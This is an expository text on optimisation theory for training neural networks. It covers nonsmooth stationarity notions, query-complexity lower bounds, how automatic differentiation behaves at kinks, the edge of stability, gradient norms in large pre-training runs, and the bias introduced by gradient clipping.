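When F is not smooth, the usual assumption is that it is Lipschitz, meaning that its value changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. Such a function has a gradient at almost every point. The Clarke subdifferential is defined at every point, including those without a gradient. At x, it consists of all limits of gradients at points approaching x, together with all weighted averages of those limits. Its elements are called subgradients. For |x|, the only subgradient is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right,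 but at zero every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient.

A point is Clarke stationary if zero is one of its subgradients, and ε-stationary if it has a subgradient of norm at most ε. Local maxima are also Clarke stationary, as *Stochastic Subgradient Descent Escapes Active Strict Saddles on Weakly Convex Functions* (2021) notes. For instance, −|x| has the same subgradients at zero as |x|. For |x| and any ε below 1, the only ε-stationary point is the minimiser, zero, so even points very close to it are not ε-stationary.

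In Goldstein's relaxed form of stationarity, a point x is (δ, ε)-Goldstein stationary if some weighted average of subgradients, taken at points within distance δ of x, has norm at most ε. For the loss |x|, every point within δ of the minimum meets this condition, because the slopes −1 and 1 both occur within distance δ of that point and average to zero.

The Moreau envelope replaces F with another function:

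F_λ(x) = min over y of F(y) + ‖y − x‖²/(2λ).

For |x|, the envelope is x²/(2λ) when |x| ≤ λ and |x| − λ/2 otherwise, so it rounds off the kink at zero. Where the envelope is differentiable, its gradient is (x − y*)/λ, where y* is the point that attains the minimum that defines the envelope. This vector is a subgradient of F at y*. So if the envelope's gradient has norm g, x lies within λg of a point where F has a subgradient of norm g.

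| Measure of stationarity for the absolute value | At distance r from the minimiser | At r = 10⁻⁹, with δ = λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the smallest Clarke subgradient | 1, or 0 if r = 0 | 1 |
| Smallest norm of an average of subgradients within δ | 1, or 0 if r ≤ δ | 0 |
| Gradient norm of the Moreau envelope | 1, or r/λ if r ≤ λ | 0.000001 |

The envelope works well if F is weakly convex, which means that adding a large enough multiple of ‖x‖² makes it convex. *Complexity of Finding Stationary Points of Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) points out that −|x| is not weakly convex. The envelope of −|x| is −|x| − λ/2, which has the same kink. The losses of ReLU networks have such downward kinks too. For example, a one-weight ReLU network trained on a single example with input 1 and target 1 has the loss (max(w, 0) − 1)²/2, whose slope drops from 0 to −1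 at w = 0.

### What a finite number of gradient calls can find

No algorithm can guarantee finding an ε-stationary point of a general Lipschitz function in a finite number of steps. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, any number of steps and any ε below 1, there is a Lipschitz function on which the algorithm has at most a 50 per cent chance of finding such a point. On a zigzag line, for example, the slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the corners, so an algorithm would have to land exactly on a corner.

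Even getting near an ε-stationary point can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the dimension d. In *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, Kornowski and Shamir (2021) construct a function that looks almost everywhere like a simple bowl with a kink at the bottom. Near the bottom, a narrow channel leads in a hidden direction to a flat region, which contains all the points with small subgradients. An algorithm gets no information about the channel's direction until it enters the channel, and in high dimension a guess is almost certain to miss.

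In the proof, an algorithm that makes T queries has a probability of at most 2T·e^(−d/36) of coming within 4/15 of a point with a subgradient of norm below 0.17, where d is the number of parameters. With 1,000 parameters, a billion queries have less than a 0.2 per cent chance of success. The bound also holds for randomised algorithms.

Zhang and colleagues give a randomised method for finding Goldstein stationary points. It keeps an average m of gradients from within distance δ of the current point x. It tries a step of length δ in the direction −m and accepts the step if F falls by more than δ‖m‖/4. Otherwise, F decreases along the step at an average rate of at most ‖m‖/4. The gradient at a random point of that step therefore tends to have a smaller component along m than m itself does, so mixing it into the average tends to make m shorter. Once ‖m‖ is at most ε, x is Goldstein stationary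 by definition.

If F starts at most Δ above its infimum, the method can accept at most 4Δ/(δε) steps before this happens. Finding each direction takes on the order of 1/ε² gradients, up to logarithmic factors, so the total number of gradients is of order 1/(δε³) in any dimension.

Kornowski (2026) proves in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* that this number is the best possible. Standard gradient-based algorithms, including randomised ones, need on the order of 1/(δε³) queries in the worst case, even with exact gradients. The worst-case function in the proof copies the structure of the method, with about 1/(δε) blocks of about 1/ε² coordinates each. An algorithm must make substantial progress in one block before the next affects the gradient.

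Cutkosky and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that the same number of queries is enough with noisy gradients, so noise does not change the rate for Lipschitz functions, though it does for smooth ones. With δ = ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, a Lipschitz function requires 10⁸ queries with or without noise, while a smooth function requires 10⁴ with exact gradients and 10⁸ with noisy ones.

The algorithm's own random choices are essential. Ding and Yuan (2026), in *Exponential Deterministic Query Complexity of Goldstein Stationarity*, prove that the number of queries a deterministic algorithm needs grows exponentially with the dimension d. For a function with Lipschitz constant 1 and Δ = 1, such an algorithm needs at least about 3.5^((d−2)/2) queries in the worst case to find a (1/2, 1/8)-Goldstein stationary point, which is more than 10²⁶ when d is 100. *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in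 Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) proves that the lower bound is larger by a factor of d when the algorithm can query function values but not gradients.

These algorithms are not plain SGD. Kornowski also treats a looser criterion, which allows gradients from any distance but adds a penalty proportional to the mean squared distance. Researchers have used it to analyse Adam and other methods used in practice. For a fixed penalty coefficient, the optimal number of queries under this criterion is of order ε^(−7/2), again with or without noise.

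A Goldstein stationary point need not look stationary. Kornowski and Shamir give the example

f(u, v) = (2δ + u) · sin(πv/(2δ)).

Its gradients at (0, δ) and (0, −δ) are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). They average to zero, so the origin is Goldstein stationary for this δ, even with ε = 0. Yet the gradient at the origin has norm π, and no point within δ of the origin has a gradient of norm below 1. On an L-smooth function, the gradient norm can exceed the Goldstein measure by at most Lδ. The curvature in this example is of order 1/δ, so Lδ is of order 1 however small δ is. A Goldstein guarantee therefore gives little information about nearby gradients unless δ is small compared with the scale on which they change.

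### When the computed gradient is zero and the true one is not

Training software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program. At a kink, the software still has to return a number. According to *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020), both TensorFlow and PyTorch return 0 as the derivative of relu(x) = max(x, 0) at x = 0. This is valid because every number from 0 to 1 is a subgradient there.

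Automatic differentiation can return a wrong derivative when a program combines several such choices. The program relu(x) − relu(−x) always outputs x, so its true derivative is 1 everywhere. At x = 0, however, automatic differentiation adds 0 and 0 and returns 0. Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, call this an artificial critical point. They also wrote three programs for relu that give the same output for every input, but for which TensorFlow returned derivatives of 0, 1 and 1/2 at zero.

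Such a point can stop training. Suppose this program's target output is 1 and the loss is (x − 1)²/2. At x = 0 the loss is 1/2 and its true gradient is −1, but the computed gradient is 0, so gradient descent stays there. With a step size of 0.5, a run from x = −1 lands exactly on 0 after one step, and a run from −3 after two. The starting points that lead to 0 are 0, −1, −3, −7 and so on. A starting point drawn from a continuous distribution avoids all of them with probability one.

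Bolte and Pauwels prove more generally that mini-batch SGD with a random initialisation avoids artificial critical points with probability one. In *Convergence of constant step stochastic gradient descent for non-smooth non-convex functions*, Bianchi, Hachem and Schechtman show that, under mild conditions, SGD with a constant step size never reaches a kink of the loss it is differentiating, from almost every starting point. All rules for choosing a derivative at a kink then produce the same run.

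Any such theorem has to exclude some step sizes as well as some starting points. Suppose the program above has two examples, with targets 0 and 2, and a step size of exactly 1. The first time SGD draws the target 0, it jumps to x = 0, whatever the current value of x. The computed gradient there is 0 for both examples, so SGD stays at 0, although the minimiser of the average loss is x = 1. A step size of 0.9 avoids this from almost every starting point.

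These results also assume exact real numbers, but a computer rounds, so it can land on a kink with positive probability. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) compares two PyTorch programs that both compute the largest of four numbers. The difference between their outputs is always zero, but its computed derivative is nonzero for some inputs.

Bianchi and colleagues also show that, for any fixed positive distance, the long-run probability that an iterate is further than this from every Clarke stationary point tends to zero as the constant step size does. This requires that F obey a form of the chain rule and that the run not escape to infinity. Projecting the parameters onto a bounded set can ensure the second condition. On |x| with a step size of 0.1, for example, the iterates end up bouncing within 0.1 of zero. A smaller step size brings them closer, but the gradient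 norm stays at 1.

### A function on which the subgradient method misses every stationary point

The subgradient method is gradient descent with a subgradient in place of the gradient. On some Lipschitz functions, its iterates can stay bounded without approaching any stationary point. In *Pathological subgradient dynamics*, Daniilidis and Drusvyatskiy (2019) build such a function from a set A of real numbers that takes up part, but not all, of the length of every interval. Let s(y) be a function with slope 1 on A and −1 elsewhere. Both slopes occur in every interval, however short, so every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient of s at every y.

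Adding a large multiple of s(y) to a smooth function of x and y gives a wide choice for the second component of the subgradient at every point. If this component is chosen to make the subgradient perpendicular to (x, y), the method circles the origin. As with scale-invariant weights, each step moves slightly outwards. But if the step sizes have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, the run stays bounded and never stops circling.

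The stationary points of this function form the line y = 0, which the run keeps crossing. Daniilidis and Drusvyatskiy therefore add a second copy of the function in two new variables, z and w, and start at (1, 0, 0, 1), so that the two pairs of variables circle a quarter turn apart. The combined function is stationary only where y and w are both zero. When one of them is zero, the other is at its farthest from zero, so no limit point of the run is stationary.

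The example relies on an unlucky choice of subgradients. At almost every point the function has a true gradient, which differs from the vector that the example uses. The structure of F can also rule out this behaviour. Suppose F is Whitney stratifiable, meaning that its graph splits into smooth pieces that fit together in a regular way. Every subgradient then gives the same rate of change almost everywhere along any smooth curve, and F decreases along the continuous-time version of the method until it reaches a stationary point. Neural network losses generally have this structure. For such losses, *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2019) proves that the values of F converge under SGD with the derivatives that the software computes.

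The parameters themselves may still never settle. Ríos-Zertuche (2020), in *Examples of pathological dynamics of the subgradient method for Lipschitz path-differentiable functions*, gives a stratifiable example in the plane. F is the distance to the unit circle, except in tiny discs around the iterates, where a slight tilt of the slope points each step a little to one side. The iterates are

x_i = (1 + (−1)^i/i) · (cos θ_i, sin θ_i), with θ_i = Σ 1/(k ln k) for k from 2 to i.

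The iterates jump back and forth across the circle, getting closer to it, while the angle θ_i grows without limit. The gradient norm exceeds 1/2 everywhere except at the stationary points, which is a very strong Łojasiewicz inequality. The usual length argument still fails because the steps lower F too little for the distance they cover. Step i is about 2/i long, but F falls only from 1/i to 1/(i + 1), because almost all of the step just carries the iterate across the kink.

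This drift does not matter in practice. The angle grows like ln ln i, so a run that has taken a million steps will not go round the circle again until about step 10³²⁰⁰. The discs also shrink so fast that a run that starts slightly to one side soon misses them and typically converges to a point on the circle.

Stationary points can still be slow to find when a function is stratifiable. The function with the hidden channel is stratifiable because it consists of linear maps, norms and maxima, but getting near its stationary points takes exponentially many steps.

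## Do gradients vanish when real networks are trained?

The theorems that prove the gradient goes to zero assume that the step size shrinks and training continues forever. Practitioners often hold the step size constant for most of a run, and they stop after a finite number of steps. In measured runs, the gradient almost vanishes when a network can fit its training data perfectly. On larger data sets, it often levels off and sometimes grows.

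### What a fixed step size leaves behind

Take F(x) = x²/2 and let the gradient noise ξ_t have mean zero and variance σ². An SGD step is then

x_{t+1} = (1 − η)x_t − ηξ_t,

so the mean square v_t of the iterate follows the rule

v_{t+1} = (1 − η)²v_t + η²σ².

For any step size between 0 and 2, the descent removes a fixed fraction of v_t at each step and the noise adds a fixed amount. The two balance at

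v = ησ²/(2 − η).

With η = 0.1 and σ = 1, this mean square is 0.053. Its square root is 0.23, the same root mean square as in the flat valley at that step size. The gradient equals x, so it has the same floor. Training for longer does not lower the floor, but halving the step size roughly halves the mean square. The average-gradient theorem allows a mean square of up to Lησ² = 0.1 here, about twice the true value.

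If the curvature is a instead of 1, the mean square of the gradient settles at aησ²/(2 − aη), and the average gap between F and its minimum settles at ησ²/(2(2 − aη)). For small steps, the mean square gradient grows with the curvature, but the gap hardly depends on it. With η = 0.001 and σ = 1, a direction with curvature 1 has a root-mean-square gradient of 0.022, and one with curvature 100 has 0.23, yet the average gap is about 0.00025 in both. A loss can therefore be very close to its minimum while steep directions keep the gradient norm large.

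### Averaging vectors and averaging norms

The update rule says that g_t = (x_t − x_{t+1})/η. If we add this up over T steps, all the intermediate iterates cancel:

(1/T) Σ g_t = (x_1 − x_{T+1})/(ηT).

If a run of T steps with learning rate η stays in a region of diameter D, the average gradient estimate has norm at most D/(ηT). With D = 10, η = 0.1 and a million steps, that bound is 0.0001. It holds without assuming that the loss is smooth, that the noise is unbiased or that the loss decreases. If the noise is unbiased and has bounded variance, its average also tends to zero as T grows, and so does the average of the true gradients.

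The average of the gradients can tend to zero even when training does not converge. Starting from x = 1, gradient descent on x²/2 with a step size of 2 jumps between 1 and −1 forever. Its gradients also alternate between 1 and −1, so their average tends to zero, but the average of their norms is 1 and the loss stays at 1/2. To assess stationarity, we need to average the norms instead, as in Ghadimi and Lan's theorem. The norm of a momentum vector can mislead in the same way, because the vector is an average of recent gradient estimates and shrinks when they cancel.

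Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, give a two-dimensional example:

f(θ₁, θ₂) = 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂.

At each minimum of f, where f = −100, the second derivative is 100 in every direction. Close to a minimum, a step of size η multiplies the distance by 1 − 100η. For η = 0.01 this factor is 0, and gradient descent converges very fast. For η = 0.04 it is −3, so the iterate lands three times as far away on the other side. The sine curve flattens further out, which keeps the run from diverging, but the run cannot settle. In a simulation of 2,000 steps, the loss and the gradient norm kept oscillating while their running averages levelled off, with the average norm at a positive value. The average gradient vector still tends to zero, because the run is bounded.

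### The edge of stability

On a quadratic with curvature a, gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηa at each step, so it diverges when a exceeds 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with exact gradients and tracked the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The sharpness tended to rise until it reached 2/η, which is 200 for a step size of 0.01, and then hovered at or just above that value. After that, the loss fluctuated over short stretches but kept falling over long ones.

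When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 during training, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only when it reached the new limit. Very small steps can keep the sharpness below the limit, but they make training much slower. In a VGG image network trained with steps small enough to follow gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. To keep it below 2/η throughout, the step size η would have to be less than 0.0009.

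This undermines the first step in deriving the gradient-norm bound. That step assumes a fixed L and requires η ≤ 1/L, which guarantees that each noiseless step lowers F by at least η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇F‖². At a curvature of 2/η, the term in brackets is zero, so no decrease is guaranteed. Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022), in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, measured the change in the loss at each step, divided by η‖∇F‖². This ratio is at most −1/2 under the theorem's conditions, but it oscillated near zero in their runs beyond the stability limit. A long run can then contain many large gradients, because a large gradient no longer guarantees a large drop in the loss.

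Ahn and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, gradient descent from almost every starting point cannot converge to a stationary point whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, though it may still converge to a flatter one. Their smallest example is the loss θ₁² tanh²θ₂ with step size η = 2/150, started at (13, 0.01). Every point with θ₂ = 0 is a minimiser with sharpness 2θ₁², which is 338 near the start. The run oscillates across this line of minimisers and moves along it until the sharpness falls to about 150, where θ₁ is about 8.7, and converges there. If θ₂² replaces tanh²θ₂, the run diverges.

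Some networks have no flat stationary points, such as those that combine scale-invariant weights with weight decay. Implementations add a small constant ε to the denominator of each normalisation, which creates stationary points where there would otherwise be none. But according to Ahn and colleagues, these points have sharpness on the order of 1/ε. With ε = 10⁻⁵, gradient descent could settle at them only with step sizes on the order of 10⁻⁵.

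These results concern exact gradients. Under SGD the sharpness does not settle at 2/η or any other fixed value, although Cohen and colleagues note that larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower.

### Measuring the full gradient

The gradient norm that training software usually logs comes from one batch of examples. If a single example's gradient has variance s², the squared norm for a batch of m examples is on average

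‖∇F‖² + s²/m,

so the logged norm overstates the true one, and for small batches it may consist almost entirely of noise. There are two remedies. One is to use a very large sample. The other is to take the inner product of the gradients from two independent batches, whose expected value is exactly ‖∇F‖².

Zhang and colleagues used large samples of about 160,000 images or 900,000 tokens of text. For a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, the estimated gradient norm fell from 2.68 with the smallest sample to 0.71 and 0.70 with the two largest. Fitting the formula above to these numbers gives an estimate of about 0.69 for the true norm. Sampling error therefore cannot explain why the measured gradient is not zero.

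In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-101, a deep image network, on the standard schedule of 90 passes through ImageNet, with the step size cut tenfold after every 30. The training loss levelled off within each stage, but the gradient norm stayed roughly the same throughout, and the noise grew. They then held the step size constant. The gradient norm was mostly between 0.4 and 0.5 at a step size of 0.1, rose above 1 at 0.01, and reached about 2 at 0.001. Extending the run at 0.01 to 300 passes did not lower the gradient norm, though the loss made no clear progress after about the fiftieth pass. Transformer-XL, a language model trained on the WikiText-103 collection of Wikipedia articles, behaved the same way under a decaying schedule and three constant step sizes.

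That smaller steps gave larger gradients is the opposite of what the quadratic predicts. A rough calculation shows how it can happen. When the expected loss has stopped changing, the descent from the gradient must cancel the increase due to curvature. If L now stands for the curvature along the step, this means

‖∇F‖² ≈ (ηL/2) · E‖g‖².

Zhang and colleagues derive a similar relation, without the factor 1/2, and call the argument heuristic. On a quadratic, the sharpness L is fixed, so a smaller step size η lowers the right-hand side. If L grows in proportion to 1/η, as it does at the edge of stability, the step size cancels out. If the noise in g also grows as η shrinks, the gradient increases. In the ImageNet runs, both the sharpness and the noise were larger at smaller step sizes, although the estimates of sharpness varied widely.

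On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the gradient norm did go to zero, because the network fits every training image. If the network gives an image's correct label probability p, the cross-entropy loss is −ln p, and the gradient with respect to the network's outputs has norm at most √2(1 − p), which is at most √2 times the loss. An average loss of 0.001 therefore limits the average norm of this gradient to about 0.0014. The gradient with respect to the parameters then vanishes along with the loss, as long as the outputs do not become too sensitive to the parameters.

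Kinks in the loss could also keep the gradient norm from shrinking, as the kink in |x| does. Zhang and colleagues dismiss this explanation, saying that Transformer-XL is differentiable, but its standard implementation contains ReLU units. GPT-2 is a better test because its activation function is smooth.

Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, included a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They trained it for a million steps, with a step size that fell linearly after a short warm-up, and estimated the full gradient every 10,000 steps from a batch of 100,000. The norm hardly fell, while the loss kept improving. They obtained three further results:

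- For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the norm rose during training.
- For the same network on CIFAR-10, it fell, both with SGD with momentum and with AdamW, the variant of Adam that most language models use.
- For BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, it fell with AdamW.

The gradient norm fell in the BERT run even though training never completed a single pass through the data set, so the norm can fall without a perfect fit. It can also fall without approaching zero.

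Tran and colleagues also checked whether steps go downhill as the standard proofs assume. After each step, they took its inner product with a fresh gradient estimate at the new point. A negative value means that the loss is still falling in the direction of the step. The average was positive in almost every deep-learning experiment, so the typical step overshot. GPT-2 was the exception, but its average also became positive when they shuffled the data or changed the data set. A run at the noise floor also gives a positive average (for F = x²/2, the expected product is ηv), but the networks' losses were still going down.

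Their measurements of smoothness connect this to the edge of stability. They measured smoothness by dividing the change in a batch's gradient between successive iterates by the distance between those iterates. In many runs this ratio was between 1,000 and a million, and it rose when the schedule lowered the step size. Lowering the step size therefore may not make η ≤ 1/L, because L rises as η falls.

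### Why the norm can double late in a run

In long runs, the gradient norm sometimes climbs steeply near the end, as the step size approaches zero. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) shows the norm more than doubling in a language model with 120 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. A run of 10 billion tokens is too short to show the effect.

Defazio traces the rise to weight decay acting on normalised layers. Let x be the weights of such a layer, g the gradient on a batch and λ the strength of the weight decay. One step of SGD gives

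x_{t+1} = (1 − λη)x_t − ηg_t.

Because the loss is scale-invariant, the gradient is orthogonal to the weights, and therefore

‖x_{t+1}‖² = (1 − λη)²‖x_t‖² + η²‖g_t‖².

If the length has stopped changing, then (2λη − λ²η²)‖x‖² = η²‖g‖². The term λ²η² is tiny in practice. Dropping it leaves

‖g‖/‖x‖ = √(2λ/η).

The loss does not appear in this formula. Defazio tested the formula on ResNet-50, using SGD with a constant step size of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. For these settings, it predicts a ratio of 0.045. The layers started with different ratios, but all soon converged to the predicted one.

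When the step size falls, the ratio has to rise. For the same λ and a step size that follows a cosine curve from 0.1 to zero, the formula gives these values:

| Share of the run completed | Step size | Equilibrium ratio of gradient to weights | Steps needed to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | 0.045 | 25,000 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.063 | 50,000 |
| 75% | 0.015 | 0.12 | 170,000 |
| 90% | 0.0024 | 0.29 | 1 million |
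| 99% | 0.000025 | 2.8 | 100 million |

The last column is 1/(4λη), the time scale on which the weights approach their equilibrium length if the gradient is inversely proportional to that length. A hundred passes through ImageNet in batches of 256 take only about 500,000 steps. Towards the end, the equilibrium length therefore changes faster than the weights can adjust, and the actual ratio rises steeply but stays far below the value given by the formula, as Defazio observed.

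The weights shrink along with the step size, and that alone makes the gradient larger, so the rise does not mean that training is moving away from a minimum. Defazio's gradient norms also come from single batches, and in language-model training they are mostly noise.

Defazio's remedy makes the weight decay proportional to the current step size, λ_t = λη_t/η_max, where η_max is the peak step size. The two step sizes then cancel, and the equilibrium ratio stays at √(2λ/η_max) for the whole run. AdamW with this change is called AdamC. In the 200-billion-token run, AdamC removed most of the rise and kept the length of the weights far steadier. It also reached a notably lower loss, even though Defazio had tuned the peak step size separately for each method. The smaller gradient may not be the reason for the lower loss, since the correction also changes how far each step turns the weights. On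 ImageNet, the corrected SGD removed the steep rise at the end, but a slow upward drift over the whole run remained.

The theory strictly covers only layers that feed directly into a normalisation, and most layers of a modern language model do not. Defazio still applied the correction to every linear layer except the last. Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, doubts that orthogonality is the explanation. Chou trained an image model on ImageNet, rescaling the weights after every step to cancel the growth in their norm caused by the part of the update perpendicular to them. This hardly changed the weight norm, the gradient norm or the accuracy, which was 77.15 per cent compared with 77.45.

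Chou derives the same correction from a weaker assumption, that updates eventually become independent of the weights. The squared length of the weights then settles at about ηC/(2λ) for any optimiser, where C is the mean squared length of an update before multiplication by the step size. Methods like Adam keep C roughly constant, so a step size four times smaller halves the length of the weights. If the loss is scale-invariant, this doubles the length of the gradient. In Chou's experiments with Scion, an optimiser that normalises its updates, the corrected weight decay again kept the weight and gradient norms stable.

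### Gradient norms in large pre-training runs

Recent reports on large language models describe patterns ranging from a late fall to a late rise. In *K2-V2* (2025), whose step size followed a cosine curve, the gradient norm drifted upwards until halfway through pre-training and then declined, but stayed above its initial level. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese model trained for 195,000 steps. Its gradient norm was stable while the step size was constant and gradually fell during the final step-size decay. The report describes this as a sign of convergence.

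*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports a mild increase in the gradient as the step size was lowered. The model had 31.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 27 trillion tokens, with the step size falling from 0.001 to 0.00001 over five trillion of them. With AdamW and scale-invariant weights, this hundredfold cut would shrink the weights tenfold at equilibrium and so raise the gradient tenfold. The weights may have had too little time to shrink that far. The training data also changed when the decay began, so the effect of the smaller step size can't be separated from the effect of the new data.

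The gradient norm at a single step can be far from typical. *Manacá-1B* (2026) reports that the norm stayed near 0.10 for most of the training of a Brazilian-Portuguese model, apart from a handful of jumps, the largest to 24.5. Each jump passed within a step or two. If the run had stopped at the largest one, its last recorded gradient norm would have been about 245 times the usual size.

The largest of these runs, described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), trained a model with 375 billion parameters on 15.1 trillion tokens. The run hardly lowered its step size, which both training phases held at its peak after a warm-up. The training code scaled down any gradient with a norm above 1, which happened on about 1.5 per cent of the steps in the first phase and 0.5 per cent in the second, so the norm was nearly always below 1. The norm was of little use for predicting spikes in the loss, which were frequent.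 It was noticeably higher only in the last ten steps before a spike, and this rise may already have been part of the spike.

The K2-Horizon team averaged four checkpoints, taken 1,500 steps apart, instead of letting the step size decay at the end of pre-training. On a quadratic loss, averaging four independent draws from the noise floor cuts the variance to a quarter, which halves the root-mean-square gradient. On a non-convex loss, averaging works only if the checkpoints fluctuate around the same low region.

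These records don't show whether the full gradient vanished, because they track the gradient norm on single batches. That norm gives at most an upper bound, so a steady level of 0.10 on random batches means that the full gradient's norm is typically no larger than about 0.10. A lower curve may also just reflect larger batches. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) measured the ratio of the weight norm to the batch gradient norm in each layer. The ratio was between 1,000 and 100,000 during training and increased with the batch size.

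### When only the distribution converges

Zhang and colleagues propose a different notion of convergence for runs whose loss levels off while the gradient does not vanish. They ask how often the run visits each part of the parameter space, rather than whether the parameters approach a point. A probability distribution over parameters is an invariant measure if parameters drawn from it still have the same distribution after one training step.

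The quadratic with noise has an invariant measure with mean zero and variance ησ²/(2 − η), which is Gaussian if the noise is Gaussian. The distribution of the iterates settles, and so does the average loss, even though the iterates themselves keep moving. For the run that jumps between 1 and −1, the invariant measure puts probability 1/2 on each point.

Zhang and colleagues prove, without assuming that F is smooth, that the expected change in the loss per step, averaged over the first n steps, shrinks like 1/√n. The core of the argument is the same cancellation as for the average gradient. The changes in the loss over n steps add up to the difference between its first and last values, so if the loss stays bounded, their average tends to zero.

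This is why we cannot use the result to judge how good the loss is. Gradient descent on x²/2 with a step size of 2 satisfies it from every starting point. The loss stays at 0.5 if training starts from x = 1 and at 5,000 if it starts from x = 100.

For networks without normalisation, the theorem also covers very little. It requires every layer's weight matrix to start so small that weight decay outweighs the gradient, and proves that the matrices then stay small. With ten layers, a weight decay of 0.0001, and Lipschitz constants of 1 for the loss and the activations, each layer must shrink vectors to at most 0.32 times their length. Ten such layers shrink every input by a factor of at least 100,000, so the network's output stays close to zero and it learns almost nothing.

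The version for batch normalisation is more realistic. It assumes that the last layer is normalised, and it limits only that layer's initial scale. With batches of 256 and the same weight decay, the limit is 320,000, and any ordinary initialisation is within it.

Even the average loss need not converge. Zhang and colleagues cite Jean-Christophe Yoccoz's example of a continuous map on a bounded region for which the running average of a smooth function never converges. The average changes by smaller and smaller amounts, but these add up to a slow, endless drift. In general, only a subsequence of the run's distributions has to approach an invariant measure. Whether gradient descent on a neural network can drift like Yoccoz's map is an open question.

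If a run has reached an invariant measure that includes non-stationary points, and the loss is twice continuously differentiable, then every sufficiently small step size lowers the expected loss at the next step. A training loss that has levelled off with a non-zero gradient is therefore not at a minimum, and cutting the step size can lower it further. This theorem covers only the first step after the cut, not the level at which the loss settles next.

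## Is the small gradient the gradient of the intended objective?

The convergence theorem bounds the gradient of F only if the gradient estimates equal that gradient on average. Many training methods break this condition, for instance by clipping large gradients or by combining models from several machines. The average update can then be zero at a point where the gradient of F is nonzero.

### What bias adds to the bound

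Suppose that the estimate at step t is g_t = ∇F(x_t) + b_t + n_t. The noise n_t has mean zero and variance at most σ². The bias b_t is the error that remains after averaging over the noise, and its norm is at most β at every step. For an L-smooth F and a step size η of at most 1/L, the descent lemma now gives

E[F(x_{t+1}) | x_t] ≤ F(x_t) − η∇F(x_t)·(∇F(x_t) + b_t) + (Lη²/2)(‖∇F(x_t) + b_t‖² + σ²).

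Since Lη is at most 1, we can replace Lη²/2 by η/2 in front of the squared norm. Expanding the square then cancels the products of ∇F(x_t) and b_t:

E[F(x_{t+1}) | x_t] ≤ F(x_t) − (η/2)‖∇F(x_t)‖² + (η/2)‖b_t‖² + Lη²σ²/2.

Adding up the steps as in the unbiased case gives

(1/T) Σ E‖∇F(x_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + Lησ² + β².

The new term β² does not depend on the number of steps or the step size. With L = Δ = σ = 1 and β = 0.1, taking 80,000 steps of size 0.005 guarantees a root-mean-square gradient of at most 0.14. Taking 800 million steps of size 0.00005 lowers this bound only to 0.1005.

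*On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) proves a more general version of this bound and shows that bias can actually keep SGD above the minimum. On F(x) = μx²/2, if every gradient estimate is too low by β, the average update vanishes at x = β/μ, where the true gradient is β and F is β²/(2μ) above its minimum. The paper also shows that, under the PL condition, the final gap is no larger than this, apart from a noise term that shrinks with the step size. The gap can still be large, for example 5 when β = 0.1 and μ = 0.001.

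Without the PL condition, a bounded bias can make the run diverge. One example is a function that equals |x| outside the interval from −1 to 1 and a parabola inside it. If the bias is −2, the average gradient estimate is always between −3 and −1, so x increases forever. The bound still holds, but with β² = 4 it gives no information, because the squared gradient never exceeds 1.

Bias does less harm if it shrinks with the gradient. If ‖b_t‖² is at most m‖∇F(x_t)‖² for some m below 1, the gradient can still go to zero, and the bound is 1/(1 − m) times larger. One such method reduces communication by sending only the k largest of the gradient's d entries, which gives m = 1 − k/d. Sending 1 per cent of the entries of an exact gradient therefore multiplies the number of steps in the guarantee by 100.

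### Clipping

Clipping shortens any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold. Suppose that the loss on an example z is (x − z)²/2, where z is 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. The expected loss has its minimum at the mean of z, which is 1. If we clip each example's gradient x − z at 1, then for x between 0 and 1 the examples with z = 0 contribute x and those with z = 10 contribute −1. The average update vanishes when

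0.9x − 0.1 = 0,

which is at x = 1/9. The true gradient there is −8/9, and the expected loss is 0.40 above its minimum.

Clipping has changed the objective. The clipped gradient is the exact gradient of a loss that is quadratic near z and linear further away, and x = 1/9 minimises the average of that loss. For a threshold c of up to 9, the minimiser is c/9, so it approaches 0, the median of z, as c shrinks and equals the mean when c = 9.

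The bias comes from the asymmetry of the data. If z were −2 or 4 with equal probability, the two gradients at the minimiser x = 1 would be 3 and −3. Clipping would turn them into 1 and −1, which still cancel.

Language-model developers usually clip the gradient of a whole batch, which causes less bias. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) quotes the training settings of GPT-3 and Llama 2, which both include a clipping threshold of 1. In the example, with batches of 100, the batch gradient at x = 1 exceeds this threshold less than once in a thousand steps, and the average update is zero at a point within 0.001 of the minimiser.

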